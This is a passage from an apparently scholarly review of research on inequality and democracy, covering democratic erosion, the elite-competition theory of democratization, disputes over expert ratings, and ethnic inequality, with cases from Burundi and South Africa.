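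### Eroders of the left and the right

Stokes develops the explanation in her book *The Backsliders*. According to the University of Chicago's *New book highlights economic inequality at the heart of democratic backsliding*, she argues that the leaders who eroded their democracies depended on some degree of grievance, frustration or nihilism about elite institutions, and that they include both right-wing ethnonationalists and left-wing populists.

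Both types can draw on the same resentment, but they direct it at different people. Morales and Correa directed it at the rich, and incomes in Bolivia and Ecuador became more equal while they were in office. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India appealed to national or religious identity, but they too favoured more generous public spending than rival right-wing parties did. So poor voters who back an eroder in the hope of a better income may get more redistribution, along with weaker courts.

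In their reply to Fiscella, Rau and Stokes give a more detailed history of the right-wing cases. From the 1980s, established left-wing parties courted urban university graduates and became less distinctly working-class. Established conservative parties still opposed social spending. That left many poorer voters without a party to represent them, and new ethnonationalist parties competed for their support. Rau and Stokes say that highly unequal countries in the global South took a different path, but they do not describe it in the reply.

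In this history, the parties' choices are part of the cause. Two countries with the same rise in inequality could turn out very differently if a mainstream party in only one of them kept its working-class voters.

### Studies that find no effect

Ansell and Samuels (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, a paper for the American Political Science Association's annual meeting. They argue that rich people have little reason to weaken democracy, because elites usually help to write a new democracy's rules and elected governments tend to respect property, while a dictator might seize it. They also note that Brazil became more equal in the 2000s without becoming more democratic, and that Turkish democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality.

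Their argument is about what elites want, so it does not address the idea that resentful voters tolerate a leader who erodes democracy. Their statistics challenge that idea more, because an effect of inequality should appear in them whether elites or voters cause it. They studied more than 100 countries since 1960, using four democracy scores from three organizations and measures of income, wealth and land inequality. They gave each country its own constant and compared its democracy score with its inequality five years earlier. Among countries that were democracies at the time, no kind of inequality had a significant effect on any score.

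Ansell and Samuels found a few exceptions when they divided the countries by wealth. In richer countries, a Gini coefficient ten points higher was associated with a Polity score about 0.4 points lower on the 21-point scale. They think such results are about what chance would produce, since only two of the 32 estimates from their fullest models were statistically significant.

The two studies may conflict less than their titles suggest, because an effect that is serious for a few countries can barely show in an average across all of them. In Ansell and Samuels's main analysis, a ten-point rise in the Gini index was associated with a fall of about 0.01 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral index, which they could not distinguish from zero. In Rau and Stokes's equation, a rise in the Gini index from 30 to 40 increases the chance of being in a spell of erosion from about 5% to 9.5%. If an eroding country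 loses 0.2 on the V-Dem index, that added risk would lower the average across all countries by about 0.01 as well.

Poor data may also have hidden an effect. In Ansell and Samuels's data, the largest fall in New Zealand's Gini coefficient is 36.8 points, and the largest rise in Israel's is 24.8. No plausible economic change is that large, so the surveys probably measured different things in different years. Such errors usually pull an estimate towards zero, especially when a study relies on changes within countries.

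Other reviews are sceptical too. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, whose work Newswise summarizes, conclude that economic history does not support the view that wealth inequality causes democracies to unravel. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* calls Rau and Stokes's finding fairly robust but "purely correlational". It also tests whether inequality becomes dangerous only above some threshold. It finds signs of this where the top 1% received more than 15% or 20% of income, but they disappear when it uses inequality from earlier years.

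### Can expert ratings detect erosion?

Rau and Stokes identify erosion from V-Dem's expert ratings, so their result depends on how accurate those ratings are. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for a global decline in democracy using evidence that requires less judgment, and did not find one. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote has, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times and tried to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, but the number murdered fell after about 2008.

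Little and Meng accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic, but they doubt the worldwide trend. Expert ratings and simple counts may differ because experts who read constant news of democratic decline judge the same conduct more harshly than they used to, or because leaders have switched to methods that the counts miss. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least some of the difference.

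V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, they argue that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, however, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. Ratings of censorship and free expression fell most often, and ratings of the conduct of elections fell least often. Experts can also revise their old scores, but since 2019 fewer than 1.4% had done so for any of the ratings behind the index, and the revisions showed no general shift towards pessimism.

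They also criticize the factual indicators. Correa abolished term limits to stay in power, but Turkey adopted them while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was centralizing authority, so Turkey would appear to have improved in a simple count. One seven-point scale of electoral competition uses its first five points for systems in which the opposition wins no seats, so a leader could do a great deal of damage and still keep a top score.

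An experiment has since tested the bias more directly. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), this half rated their country 0.31 on average, and the other half 0.35, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also asked about local restaurants, and answering the global question first made experts more pessimistic about them, by a statistically significant 0.08.

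The experiment is reassuring, but it cannot rule out bias. Its margin of error for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants, and a single survey question is a poor substitute for years of bad news. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, had already objected that earlier tests did not address bias that changes over time. They also ask why leaders who weaken rights and institutions are not staying in power longer.

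Expert bias could create a false link between inequality and erosion only if experts became stricter mainly in unequal countries. If experts everywhere became stricter together, a separate constant for each year would absorb most of the change, and Rau and Stokes's result also holds when they include these constants. Stricter ratings mainly in unequal countries are possible, since most V-Dem experts live in or come from the countries they rate, and inequality may make them cynical just as it does other citizens. But they would have to become steadily more cynical, because Rau and Stokes count declines over five years, not low scores.

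### Wealth inequality and the American states

Some researchers find that wealth inequality affects democracy but income inequality does not. *Democracy in Unequal Times* (Jia 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Nottingham, followed 140 countries at five-year intervals from 1970 to 2020. Greater wealth inequality was associated with lower democracy scores, mainly in countries that were already democratic, and the damage grew over time. Income inequality had no significant effect. Ansell and Samuels found no effect of wealth inequality, but their wealth data begin only in 2000, which leaves little time for slow changes to appear.

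If Jia is right, the account based on voters' grievances may need changing, because people notice pay and prices more easily than other people's share portfolios. If the effect came only from wealth, that would suggest that money buys political influence, though Jia does not test which mechanism is responsible.

Comparing places within one country avoids many of the differences between nations. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, a working paper from the Stone Center on Socio-Economic Inequality, compares estimates of wealth inequality in the fifty states with the State Democracy Index, which scores states on matters such as district boundaries and access to voting. States with more unequal wealth had lower scores. Scores also fell within states as wealth became more concentrated, after controlling for lasting differences between states and changes common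 to all of them. The link was strongest for the shares of wealth held by the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

In states where wealth inequality was rising, growing Republican strength in the legislature was also associated with falling scores. Jacob Grumbach, the political scientist who built the index, had earlier found that Republican control of state government was a main predictor of decline. Inequality may matter in the states mostly when a party willing to change the rules gains power, which is close to Carothers and Press's point about leaders. The states share one national party system, so the pattern may not hold in other countries.

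### Cause and correlation

Rau and Stokes consider reverse causation unlikely, and some of their cases support this view. Inequality fell in Bolivia and Ecuador while democracy eroded, so the effect of erosion on inequality in those two countries would have made the link between inequality and erosion look weaker. Other leaders who eroded democracy may have enriched their allies, which would make the link look stronger. The main models do not correct for either possibility.

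It is harder to rule out that a third factor causes both inequality and erosion. Including a constant for each country controls only for factors that don't change over time. The decline of manufacturing, for example, could widen the income gap and also break up the unions that once tied workers to mainstream parties. A country would then become more unequal and more likely to elect a leader who erodes democracy, even if inequality had no effect on that choice. Rau and Stokes themselves describe several developments of this kind in discussing globalization, deregulation and changing parties.

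To separate these explanations, researchers would need a change in inequality unrelated to a country's politics or job market, and such changes are rare. Stokes recommends narrowing income gaps to protect democracy. Higher taxes and benefits should help if inequality itself causes the resentment. But if the resentment comes from lost jobs and lost standing, a government could lower the Gini coefficient by several points without making voters less angry.

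## Newly rich groups that lack political power

Ansell and Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, argue that one kind of inequality helps dictatorships become democracies, whereas most of the theories described so far treat inequality as a danger to democracy. In their elite-competition theory, democracy arises when newly rich people who have no say in government seek protection from those who rule. Redistributive models start from the fear of poor voters, but in this theory the newly rich fear their current rulers more.

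### Landlords, bourgeoisie and masses

The theory has three actors. A small elite owns much of the land and controls the state. The bourgeoisie owns little land but receives a large share of industrial income. The masses are the great majority of the population and get little income from land or industry. The elite can tax the other two groups, or seize their property, and keep the proceeds.

Redistributive models usually assume that the rich are a single group and that they pay nothing to the government under a dictatorship. Ansell and Samuels reject both assumptions in *An Elite-Competition Model of Democratization*. In their model, a factory owner can be very rich and still lose a great deal to a government of landlords. In the basic version, the masses stay out of the contest between these two groups, because rebelling alone would cost them more than they earn.

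The idea comes from the economists Douglass North and Mancur Olson, and before them from John Locke. A state strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to break them, and an absolute ruler who promises to respect property can change his mind. This is the same commitment problem, but here rulers cannot make a credible promise to people with money.

### When the newly rich rebel

An earlier working paper by Ansell and Samuels, *Inequality and Democratisation*, gives the mathematics. A bourgeois household earns y and expects to lose a share a of it under the dictatorship, either as tax or through the risk of losing everything. If the bourgeoisie takes power, it sets a tax rate d for everyone and spends the money on public goods, which are worth V to the household. A rebellion succeeds with probability p and costs the household c. Rebelling pays if:

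p[(a − d)y + V] > c

Suppose the household earns 5, the dictatorship takes 40% of that, the new government would take 15%, and the public goods are worth 0.5. Winning would be worth 1.75 to the household. If rebellion costs 0.7, the household will support it only if the chance of success is more than 40%. A household that earns 3 would gain only 1.25, so it would need a chance of more than 56%.

The bourgeoisie's chance of success depends on how rich it is compared with the landlords, since money buys weapons, newspapers and allies. New industrial wealth gives the bourgeoisie more to protect and makes it more likely to win. Industrial growth also means that a given tax rate pays for more public goods.

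Concentrated landownership has the opposite effect. It makes landlords richer and everyone else poorer, so the bourgeoisie has less wealth to protect from seizure and less chance of winning political power.

Landlords who see a rebellion coming can fight or share power. If they fight, they may lose and have to share power anyway, so by conceding they give up only the chance of winning and keeping power to themselves. Suppose a landlord's household would lose 30 by sharing power and 12 by fighting, whichever side wins. If the bourgeoisie has a 60% chance of winning, fighting saves the household an expected 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is exactly what it loses by fighting. Above 60%, the landlords do better to concede. They would therefore fight a bourgeoisie with a 50% chance of winning but agree to peaceful reform if that chance were 70%.

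All this assumes that the dictatorship takes more from the bourgeoisie than the new government would. A dictator who leaves business alone and builds good roads gives manufacturers much less reason to rebel.

### China in 1880 and Britain in 1867

In the theory, income inequality is a sign that the bourgeoisie is growing. Ansell and Samuels illustrate this by comparing China in 1880 with Britain in 1867. China had about 370 million people, of whom perhaps 2% belonged to the middle or upper class. Almost everyone else was about equally poor, so the Gini coefficient of income was only 0.24. In Britain, where industry had created a large urban middle class, it was 0.51.

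Even with China's low Gini coefficient, the two-group formula implies that the top 2% could have received as much as 26% of all income, or about 17 times as much per person as everyone else. The coefficient was low because the other 98% were too poor for their incomes to differ much.

An invented society of 100 people starts out much like China in 1880. When 18 of its poor move into trade and industry, they form a new middle class, which raises the figure.

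| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 2 people earning 17 each | 2 people earning 17 each |
| Bourgeoisie | None | 18 people earning 5 each |
| Poor | 98 people earning 1 each | 80 people earning 1 each |
| Landlords' share of income | 26% | 17% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The Gini coefficient has nearly doubled, even though nobody has become poorer and the landlords' share has fallen by a third. A redistributive model would predict more danger for the rich, because mean income has risen from 1.32 to 2.04 while the median voter still earns 1. Ansell and Samuels would focus on the 18 people in the middle, who have no vote but together now earn almost three times as much as the landlords.

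These 18 are not the middle class Aristotle had in mind. According to the summary of the book in Gilas (2016), *Democratización, desigualdad y redistribución*, the people called middle class in developing countries typically earned two to ten times the average wage, which put them in the top quarter or even the top tenth. A low Gini coefficient in such a country usually meant that most people were equally poor. Aristotle, like Ansell and Samuels, expects a larger middle class to help, but a researcher testing the two claims with Gini coefficients would look for opposite results.

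Sweden shows a similar pattern over time. Its Gini coefficient rose from 0.44 to a peak of about 0.49 in the late nineteenth century, and the country held what Ansell and Samuels count as its first democratic election in 1911. Incomes became much more equal only later.

The Gini coefficient can also rise for reasons unrelated to an independent bourgeoisie, such as a dictator's relatives taking over the oil company. Ansell and Samuels acknowledge that the source of the inequality matters, and say their argument would need to change for Gini coefficients above about 0.7. Real societies almost never reach that level, but a community with far richer digital members might.

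### Tests on data since the nineteenth century

In the chapter *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels use one set of income data for 1820 to 1992 and another, with more countries, for 1955 to 2004. In both periods, dictatorships were more likely to democratize when income was more unequally distributed, and less likely to when land was.

The working paper estimates the size of these effects from historical data on 55 countries, with tests that run from 1850 to 1993. Moving a dictatorship from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of Gini coefficients made democratization in a given year four to six times as likely. The same move in rural inequality cut the chance to between an eighth and a twelfth of its earlier level. These comparisons are between extremes, and most pairs of countries would differ by much less.

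Their own measure of rural inequality is the share of farmland outside family farms multiplied by the share of the population outside cities. A family farm is one that the family owns and works itself, with no more than four workers.

A Gini coefficient 0.1 higher was associated with a long-run gain of about 1.9 points on Polity's 21-point democracy scale. This estimate compares each country with itself over time and is only just statistically significant. The gain was 4.9 points when Ansell and Samuels ignored all declines in democracy.

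They also tested Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democratization is most likely at middling inequality. A curved relationship fitted the data worse than a straight one. Where a curve did appear, it turned down only at a Gini coefficient of about 0.53, which is higher than in three-quarters of the dictatorships. None of the tests supported Boix's expectation that equal dictatorships are the most likely to democratize.

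The results weaken under the strictest test, which adds a constant for each country and each year to the yes-or-no models. Neither kind of inequality then has a statistically significant effect, although both estimates keep the expected sign. This test drops about a third of the cases, so it may have too little data left. In the postwar data, the yes-or-no models link income inequality to democratization only at the 10% level, and rural inequality has no significant effect. The Polity models for the same years show stronger results, even after Ansell and Samuels control for region, oil exports, a Muslim majority and a communist past.

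Two other researchers, Knutsen and Houle, found no robust evidence that income inequality affects democratization in either direction. Their results do not rule out the theory, since both relied mainly on how income is split between capital and labour, which is a poor measure of whether the owners of capital hold power. But independent studies ought to find an effect this large more often.

### Problems with the inequality data

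Nobody measured income distribution every year in the nineteenth century. The historical data come from the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who estimated distributions for a handful of benchmark years and often used the same estimate for neighbouring countries. Ansell and Samuels filled in the years between by drawing straight lines between these estimates. Their thousands of yearly observations therefore rest on far fewer separate estimates, so the statistical tests may overstate how certain the results are.

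Random errors in the Gini coefficient would normally hide an effect instead of creating one. Ansell and Samuels also found similar results using two separate sources of income data and several measures of democracy.

A different weakness of their rural measure is that it falls when people move to the cities, even if land ownership doesn't change. Suppose family farms hold 30% of the land and 80% of people live in the countryside. Rural inequality is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If half of the rural population moves to the cities and the land stays in the same hands, the figure falls to 0.28. Some of the apparent effect of landlords could therefore come from urbanization, which might help democracy by bringing workers together, as Rueschemeyer and the Stephenses argued. The tests control for income and education, which should remove part of this effect but probably not all.

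An overall Gini coefficient also cannot show whether inequality comes from a growing industrial sector or from a wider gap within it. Both have much the same effect in Ansell and Samuels's model, so they accept the combined figure. Gilas praises the book but thinks the field probably needs a better indicator, or at least needs to interpret the Gini coefficient differently for each type of economy.

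Some transitions to democracy don't fit the theory. The communist countries of Eastern Europe had some of the world's most equal incomes and hardly any bourgeoisie, yet most of them held free elections within a year or two of 1989. Taiwan industrialized and then democratized with a Gini coefficient of around 0.3. Its land reform of the 1950s had broken up large estates, so Taiwan supports the theory's claim about land but not its claim about income.

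China is harder to explain now than it was in 1880. Its official Gini coefficient has been close to 0.47 in recent years, and it has a large class of rich people who cannot vote the rulers out. In the University of Oxford interview *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell suggests one reason they may stay quiet. If they can move money abroad, for instance into London houses, they can escape the state without reforming it. While Boix argued that mobile wealth makes the rich less afraid of voters, Ansell thinks it also makes the newly rich less afraid of a dictator. He adds that mobile wealth makes ruling less profitable, since there is less to seize, so the overall effect is unclear.

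### A vote for people like themselves

In this theory, the bourgeoisie most wants a partial democracy, in which it shares power with the landlords and the masses still cannot vote. Such a regime protects the bourgeoisie's property from the rulers and keeps taxes low. The evidence on transitions fits this. Ansell and Samuels divided regimes into full autocracies, partial democracies and full democracies. They found that moving from a very low to a very high Gini coefficient raised the chance of a transition from autocracy to partial democracy by 12 percentage points, but barely changed the chance of a direct transition to full democracy. Inequality also did not help explain which partial democracies later became full ones.

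Gilas reports that where both land and income are very unequal, the likely result is only a partial democracy or a dictatorship that holds competitive but unfair elections. The bourgeoisie is strong enough to demand concessions, but the landlords can still limit them.

Liberal philosophers disagreed about how far the argument from property should go. Ansell and Samuels note that Locke wanted to limit the vote to men with property because he thought only taxpayers should have representatives. James Mill thought a wider vote protected better against tyranny, and he did not expect the poor to use it against the rich.

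The bourgeoisie may accept votes for everyone if it cannot win alone. An alliance with the masses is more likely to win and costs each household less, but the masses will then set a higher tax. If a full democracy would tax the household that earns 5 at 30% and provide public goods worth 0.7, winning is worth 1.2 to that household instead of 1.75.

| Bourgeoisie's chance alone | Expected gain alone, after a cost of 0.7 | Chance with the masses | Expected gain with the masses, after a cost of 0.5 |
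|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 80% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 90% | 0.58 |

A weaker bourgeoisie does better with allies, while a stronger one prefers to act alone and keep the vote to itself. So the newly rich may help everyone else most when they are rich enough to threaten the rulers but still need allies.

In practice, suffrage usually expanded further after workers had organized or during a war. Sweden's reform of 1866 replaced a parliament of four estates, but only about a fifth of adult men met the property and income requirements to vote for the new lower house. Most men gained the vote in 1909, after a general strike. Women gained it after the First World War, when revolution in Germany had alarmed Swedish conservatives. The elite-competition theory explains the first of these reforms fairly well. The later ones look more like concessions to a threat from below, as redistributive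 models describe.

Even a limited reform helps the poor somewhat. In the University of Oxford interview, Ansell points out that dictatorships have often funded themselves with tribute and salt taxes, which fall heavily on poor people, and that democracies seize property much less often. But much of the early public spending in a new democracy goes to the upper middle class, so reform probably won't transfer a large amount of income from rich to poor.

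### The dispute over Britain

Britain is the theory's main example, but it fits less well than the comparison with China suggests. By 1867 Parliament had long controlled taxation and much of the middle class could already vote, so a Manchester manufacturer had little reason to fear that the government would confiscate his mill. Those who gained the vote that year were mainly urban working men.

Ansell answers that the working class was less poor than the label implies. In most countries, he says, its members earned well above the median, and sometimes above the mean. The people at the bottom were farm labourers, domestic servants and the casually employed, and the 1867 Act left most of them without the vote. On this view, skilled workers were another rising group that wanted protection.

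This answer reconciles the British case with the theory but makes the theory harder to test, since almost any group that organized successfully will have earned more than a farm labourer. It would also change how other evidence counts, because the students and civil servants who protested in Niger, for example, could be classed either as allies of the poor or as a privileged group protecting its income.

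The Third Reform Act of 1884 fits this explanation less well, because many of the new voters were farm labourers, the poorest large group in the country. Only about a third of men could vote after 1867, so by the rule that a majority of men must have the vote, Britain became a democracy after 1884.

Landlords could profit from political power without confiscating mills. Until 1846 the Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which raised landowners' rental income and the price of bread. Manufacturers paid for this indirectly, because their workers needed higher wages to buy food. Parliament repealed the laws after the middle class had gained the vote but before most workers had, as the theory would predict.

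Ansell and Samuels also draw on the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, who offer another reason why people who already had the vote might extend it to others. Crowded industrial towns needed sewers and clean water, but politicians who answered to a small electorate could win with favours for a few supporters. A larger electorate rewarded spending that benefited everyone. This explains why some of the rich wanted reform even when they faced no threat of confiscation or revolution.

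Other accounts of 1867 rely less on economics. In 1866, demonstrators broke down the railings of Hyde Park, which Acemoglu and Robinson would count as pressure from below. Benjamin Disraeli, who steered the bill through the Commons for the Conservatives, also wanted to outdo the Liberals. All these motives could have operated at once, and historians cannot use a Gini coefficient of 0.51 to choose among them.

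British inequality may not have been rising. Estimates by Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, whose work Ansell and Samuels use for China, put England and Wales at about the same level already in 1801–03. The economic historian Charles Feinstein also disputed Williamson's claim that British pay became much more unequal in the first half of the nineteenth century. If inequality was already that high around 1800, its level cannot explain why reform came in 1832 and 1867. A change in who was rich could still support the theory, because industrial fortunes replaced landed ones over these decades, but the Gini coefficient does not measure that change.

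### Why income inequality may not affect survival

Once a democracy exists, the same assumptions no longer clearly predict how income inequality affects its survival. A richer bourgeoisie would lose more if the landlords returned to power, and it has more money to spend on stopping them. But its wealth also makes a coup more tempting, because there is more to seize. And if the masses can vote, a rich bourgeoisie may grow tired of paying the taxes they vote for and support a coup itself, as parts of the South American middle class did. These effects could cancel out or leave a small net effect in either direction.

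Land inequality should be more consistently harmful. Rich landlords lose more when other people set the taxes, and they have a better chance of taking power back.

The working paper's evidence supports the first of these expectations better than the second. Ansell and Samuels found no significant effect of income inequality on moves away from democracy. They also found none for rural inequality when they sorted regimes into three categories. Rural inequality was linked to falling Polity scores in one of two models, but not in the other, which compares each country only with itself.

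Haggard and Kaufman found nearly the reverse for democratic breakdowns after 1960, which were related to income inequality but not to land inequality. The difference may be partly due to the period. By the 1980s landlords mattered less in many countries, and the officers who carried out most coups had their own reasons for wanting power.

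## Inequality between ethnic and other identity groups

People move between economic groups such as landlords and manufacturers, as when a manufacturer buys an estate or a landlord loses one. Ethnic, racial and religious groups are much harder to join or leave, so an income gap between them may threaten democracy more than an equally large gap between individuals.

A country where 10% of people receive half of the income can have a Gini coefficient of 0.40 whatever the ethnicity of those people. If they come from every ethnic group, they share languages, places of worship and sometimes relatives with the poor, but if they all belong to one minority, people can often tell who is rich from a surname or an accent. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the Gini coefficient does not capture inequality between ethnic groups, and that researchers who relied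 on it were too quick to dismiss grievances as a cause of civil war.

### Why group membership matters

The development economist Frances Stewart (2002), in *Horizontal Inequalities*, uses "horizontal inequality" for gaps between culturally defined groups and "vertical inequality" for gaps between individuals. She thinks horizontal inequality matters most where people cannot easily change groups, because otherwise members of a poor group would leave it. In a community with human and digital members, no human could move to the digital group. People also care about their group's standing, so even a prosperous member of a poor group may resent the group's position.

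Cultural differences alone seldom cause violence. Stewart cites the anthropologist Abner Cohen, who observed that people joke about each other's customs but fight over power and resources. A common language and history then help leaders organize the fight. The groups may be fairly recent. People in Rwanda and Burundi killed and died over the distinction between Hutu and Tutsi, which some historians think colonial rulers had largely invented for administrative convenience.

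Houle, Kenny and Park argue in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting* that people are more likely to vote along ethnic lines when their group is much richer or poorer than others, especially if incomes within the group are similar. In a country where 85% of voters belong to one group and 15% to another, a party with all of the minority's votes would still need about 41% of the majority's to win. If nearly everyone votes with their own group, that party will lose every election. Parties usually accept defeat because they may win next time, so this party has less reason to accept it.

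Inequality within a group can reduce the danger to democracy. Suppose a minority's average income is three times the national mean of 100. If every member earns 300, they all lose from redistributive taxes and would gain from a government that abolished those taxes. If a quarter earn 900 and the rest earn 100, the group's average is still 300, but three-quarters of the members earn only the national mean, so redistribution costs them little. The rich quarter could not count on them to support a coup against taxes, and would have to offer them something else to win their support.

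### Rich and poor groups in civil wars

Most early statistical studies of horizontal inequality were about civil war. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, laid a map of ethnic settlement areas over a map of economic output to estimate each group's income per head. They measured its distance from the national average as:

Inequality = [ln(g/G)]²

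Here g is the group's income per head and G is the country's. Because the logarithm is squared, a group with twice the average income scores 0.48, and so does a group with half the average. A group with three times the average, or a third of it, scores 1.21.

In their model for 1991 to 2005, the odds that a group enters a civil war are about 2.3 times those of an average group at a score of 0.48, and about 8 times at a score of 1.21. Having no share in the national government roughly triples the odds at any level of income. Both rich and poor groups fought more often than average ones. In Yugoslavia, for instance, the Slovenes and Croats were well above the average and the Albanians of Kosovo far below it. A rich region may want to stop subsidizing the others, while a poor one may blame the central government for its poverty.

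These estimates come from only 42 outbreaks of war and a map of output in 1990 alone. The link with inequality also appears mainly in wars over territory rather than over control of the government. A group that wants to secede may leave democracy intact in the rest of the country, and most democracies that end are overthrown in coups. The results make it more plausible that group inequality leads to conflict, but they don't show that it brings down democracies.

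### Between-group inequality and breakdown

In *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy*, Houle (2015) tested that directly, applying the same formula to 241 ethnic groups in 71 democracies between 1960 and 2007. He took incomes from surveys that also recorded ethnicity. In poor countries, where many people earn little cash, he instead counted possessions such as radios, bicycles and refrigerators. He measured inequality within each group by its Gini coefficient. He identified which groups had started each democratic breakdown and estimated the chance that a given group would start one in a given year.

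| Inequality within the group | Yearly chance of starting a breakdown, at average between-group inequality | The same chance when between-group inequality is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 0.044% | 0.66% |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.106% | 0.027% |

The risk rises fifteenfold for a group whose members have similar incomes, but falls for a group whose members have very unequal incomes. The standard deviation of the inequality score is about four times the mean, so the comparison is between a group with an average score and one with a score five times as high.

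In Houle's main model, each additional point of between-group inequality changes the index that determines the risk by:

0.261 − 0.646 × (within-group Gini coefficient)

The effect of between-group inequality is positive for groups with little internal inequality and falls to zero when the coefficient for within-group inequality reaches about 0.40. It stops being statistically significant at about 0.37. A study that ignored within-group inequality would average the positive and negative effects together, and when Houle left it out, he found no effect of between-group inequality. He found the same pattern when he compared whole countries instead of groups.

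Poor groups started fewer democratic breakdowns than rich ones, and groups with no place in the government started fewer than those that had one. Resentment therefore does not fully explain these breakdowns. A coup needs officers or ministers, and a group shut out of power has few of either. In Sierra Leone in 1967, a Mende-dominated party lost an election to one supported by the Temne and Limba, and Mende officers overthrew the new government within hours. Poor groups do sometimes take part, as in Ecuador in 2000, when the main indigenous organization joined junior officers in forcing out the president.

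### Few breakdowns and uncertain measures

Houle's data contain more than 5,200 yearly observations of groups but only 39 breakdowns. Several groups started some of these together, so there are 43 cases in which a group started a breakdown. At the lower estimated risk, 0.044% a year, a dataset of this size would contain about two such cases. That estimate is therefore a model's prediction for a group that is typical in other respects, and nobody could check it by counting cases. The fifteenfold increase could change a lot if historians reclassified a few coups.

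Some of the 39 also had little to do with ethnicity. Peru is the most ethnically unequal country in the data and its democracy fell three times, but Houle says that Alberto Fujimori's takeover in 1992 was not an ethnic coup. He does, however, get similar results for sub-Saharan Africa using data on the ethnicity of coup leaders. The surveys are another weakness. Houle used the survey closest in time to each observation, but nearly all of them date from after 1980. To explain the Nigerian coup of 1966, which he attributes to the Igbo, he had to rely on incomes from long after the Biafran war had ruined many Igbo.

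A dissertation by the political scientist Lasse Leipziger compares six measures of ethnic inequality, including this one, and finds that they are mostly weakly correlated. Only two of the 14 correlations between them are above 0.4, whereas measures of democracy usually correlate at 0.8 or more. One measure, based on satellite images of lights at night, has a slightly negative correlation with Houle's. When Leipziger repeated four published studies with different measures, Houle's among them, the results generally depended on which measure he used.

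Leipziger's own analysis still links ethnic inequality to democratic breakdown. Using V-Dem's expert ratings of unequal access to public services between groups, he finds that a rise of one standard deviation within a country nearly doubles the yearly risk of breakdown. Neither a comparable rating of inequality between individuals nor the Gini coefficient has a significant effect in the same test. He finds no link between ethnic inequality and democratization, apparently because ethnic inequality in dictatorships goes with both more protest and more repression.

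Panzano (2023), in *Do mutually reinforcing cleavages harm democracy?*, points out that V-Dem's experts rate "social groups", which may not be ethnic ones. He used surveys instead, covering up to 439 groups in 97 countries, including dictatorships, between 1981 and 2021. Countries became less democratic when income gaps between their groups widened. Unequal political rights and social exclusion had no significant effect. The income effect is small in any one year. If a group moved from the national average income to twice that average, the model would predict an extra yearly decline of about 0.009 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1.

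Unlike Houle, Panzano finds this without considering inequality within groups. Both results can be right, since Panzano studies gradual decline as well as breakdown, but they leave unclear how much inequality within groups matters. In a later book, *Autocratization as Ethnocratization*, he argues that ethnic inequality is most dangerous when a party hostile to pluralism governs and the opposition is divided.

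All of these studies find an effect in the same direction, unlike studies of inequality between individuals, whose results conflict. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Burundi

A rich minority that is too small to win elections has the strongest reason to fear majority rule. In *World on Fire* (2003), the law professor Amy Chua argues that elections in countries with such a minority can lead to attacks on the minority's property, to a dictatorship that protects the minority, or to mass violence against it. Burundi, South Africa and Malaysia all faced this problem, with different results.

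Tutsi are about 14% of Burundi's population and Hutu about 85%. Tutsi officers ruled from 1966 to 1993, and government jobs, the main route to wealth in a poor farming country, went mostly to Tutsi. In 1972, after a Hutu uprising, the army killed at least 100,000 Hutu, targeting educated people in particular.

In June 1993 Melchior Ndadaye became the first Hutu to win Burundi's presidency, with about 65% of the vote. He appointed a Tutsi prime minister and gave cabinet posts to the party he had defeated, but Tutsis still controlled the army. Soldiers murdered him that October. Some 300,000 people died in the civil war that followed. In 1996 Pierre Buyoya, the Tutsi officer who had lost the 1993 election, seized power. The coup was one of the few democratic breakdowns that Haggard and Kaufman attribute to elites resisting redistribution.

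Sharing cabinet posts had not reassured the soldiers. Burundi's Arusha peace agreement of 2000 and constitution of 2005 went further, giving Tutsi half of the Senate and 40% of the seats in the lower house, nearly three times their share of the population. Neither Hutu nor Tutsi could hold more than half of the posts in the army, which made both a Tutsi coup and a purge of Tutsi soldiers much harder.

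The drawback of the quotas was that votes no longer counted equally and candidates' ethnicity became a permanent part of the electoral law. The quotas also did not stop a Hutu-led government from becoming authoritarian. A former rebel movement won the 2005 election and recruited its own Tutsi members to fill reserved seats, so it could share offices between ethnic groups without sharing power with its opponents. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third term, which his opponents considered unconstitutional. His government put down mass protests, and a Hutu general led a failed coup against him.

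### South Africa after 1994

When negotiations with the African National Congress (ANC) began in 1990, white South Africans controlled the army, the civil service and most of the economy. They were 11% of the population in the 1996 census. Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, argued in 1992 that the movement had not defeated its enemy in war, and that officials and soldiers could wreck a new government. He proposed sharing power for a limited time.

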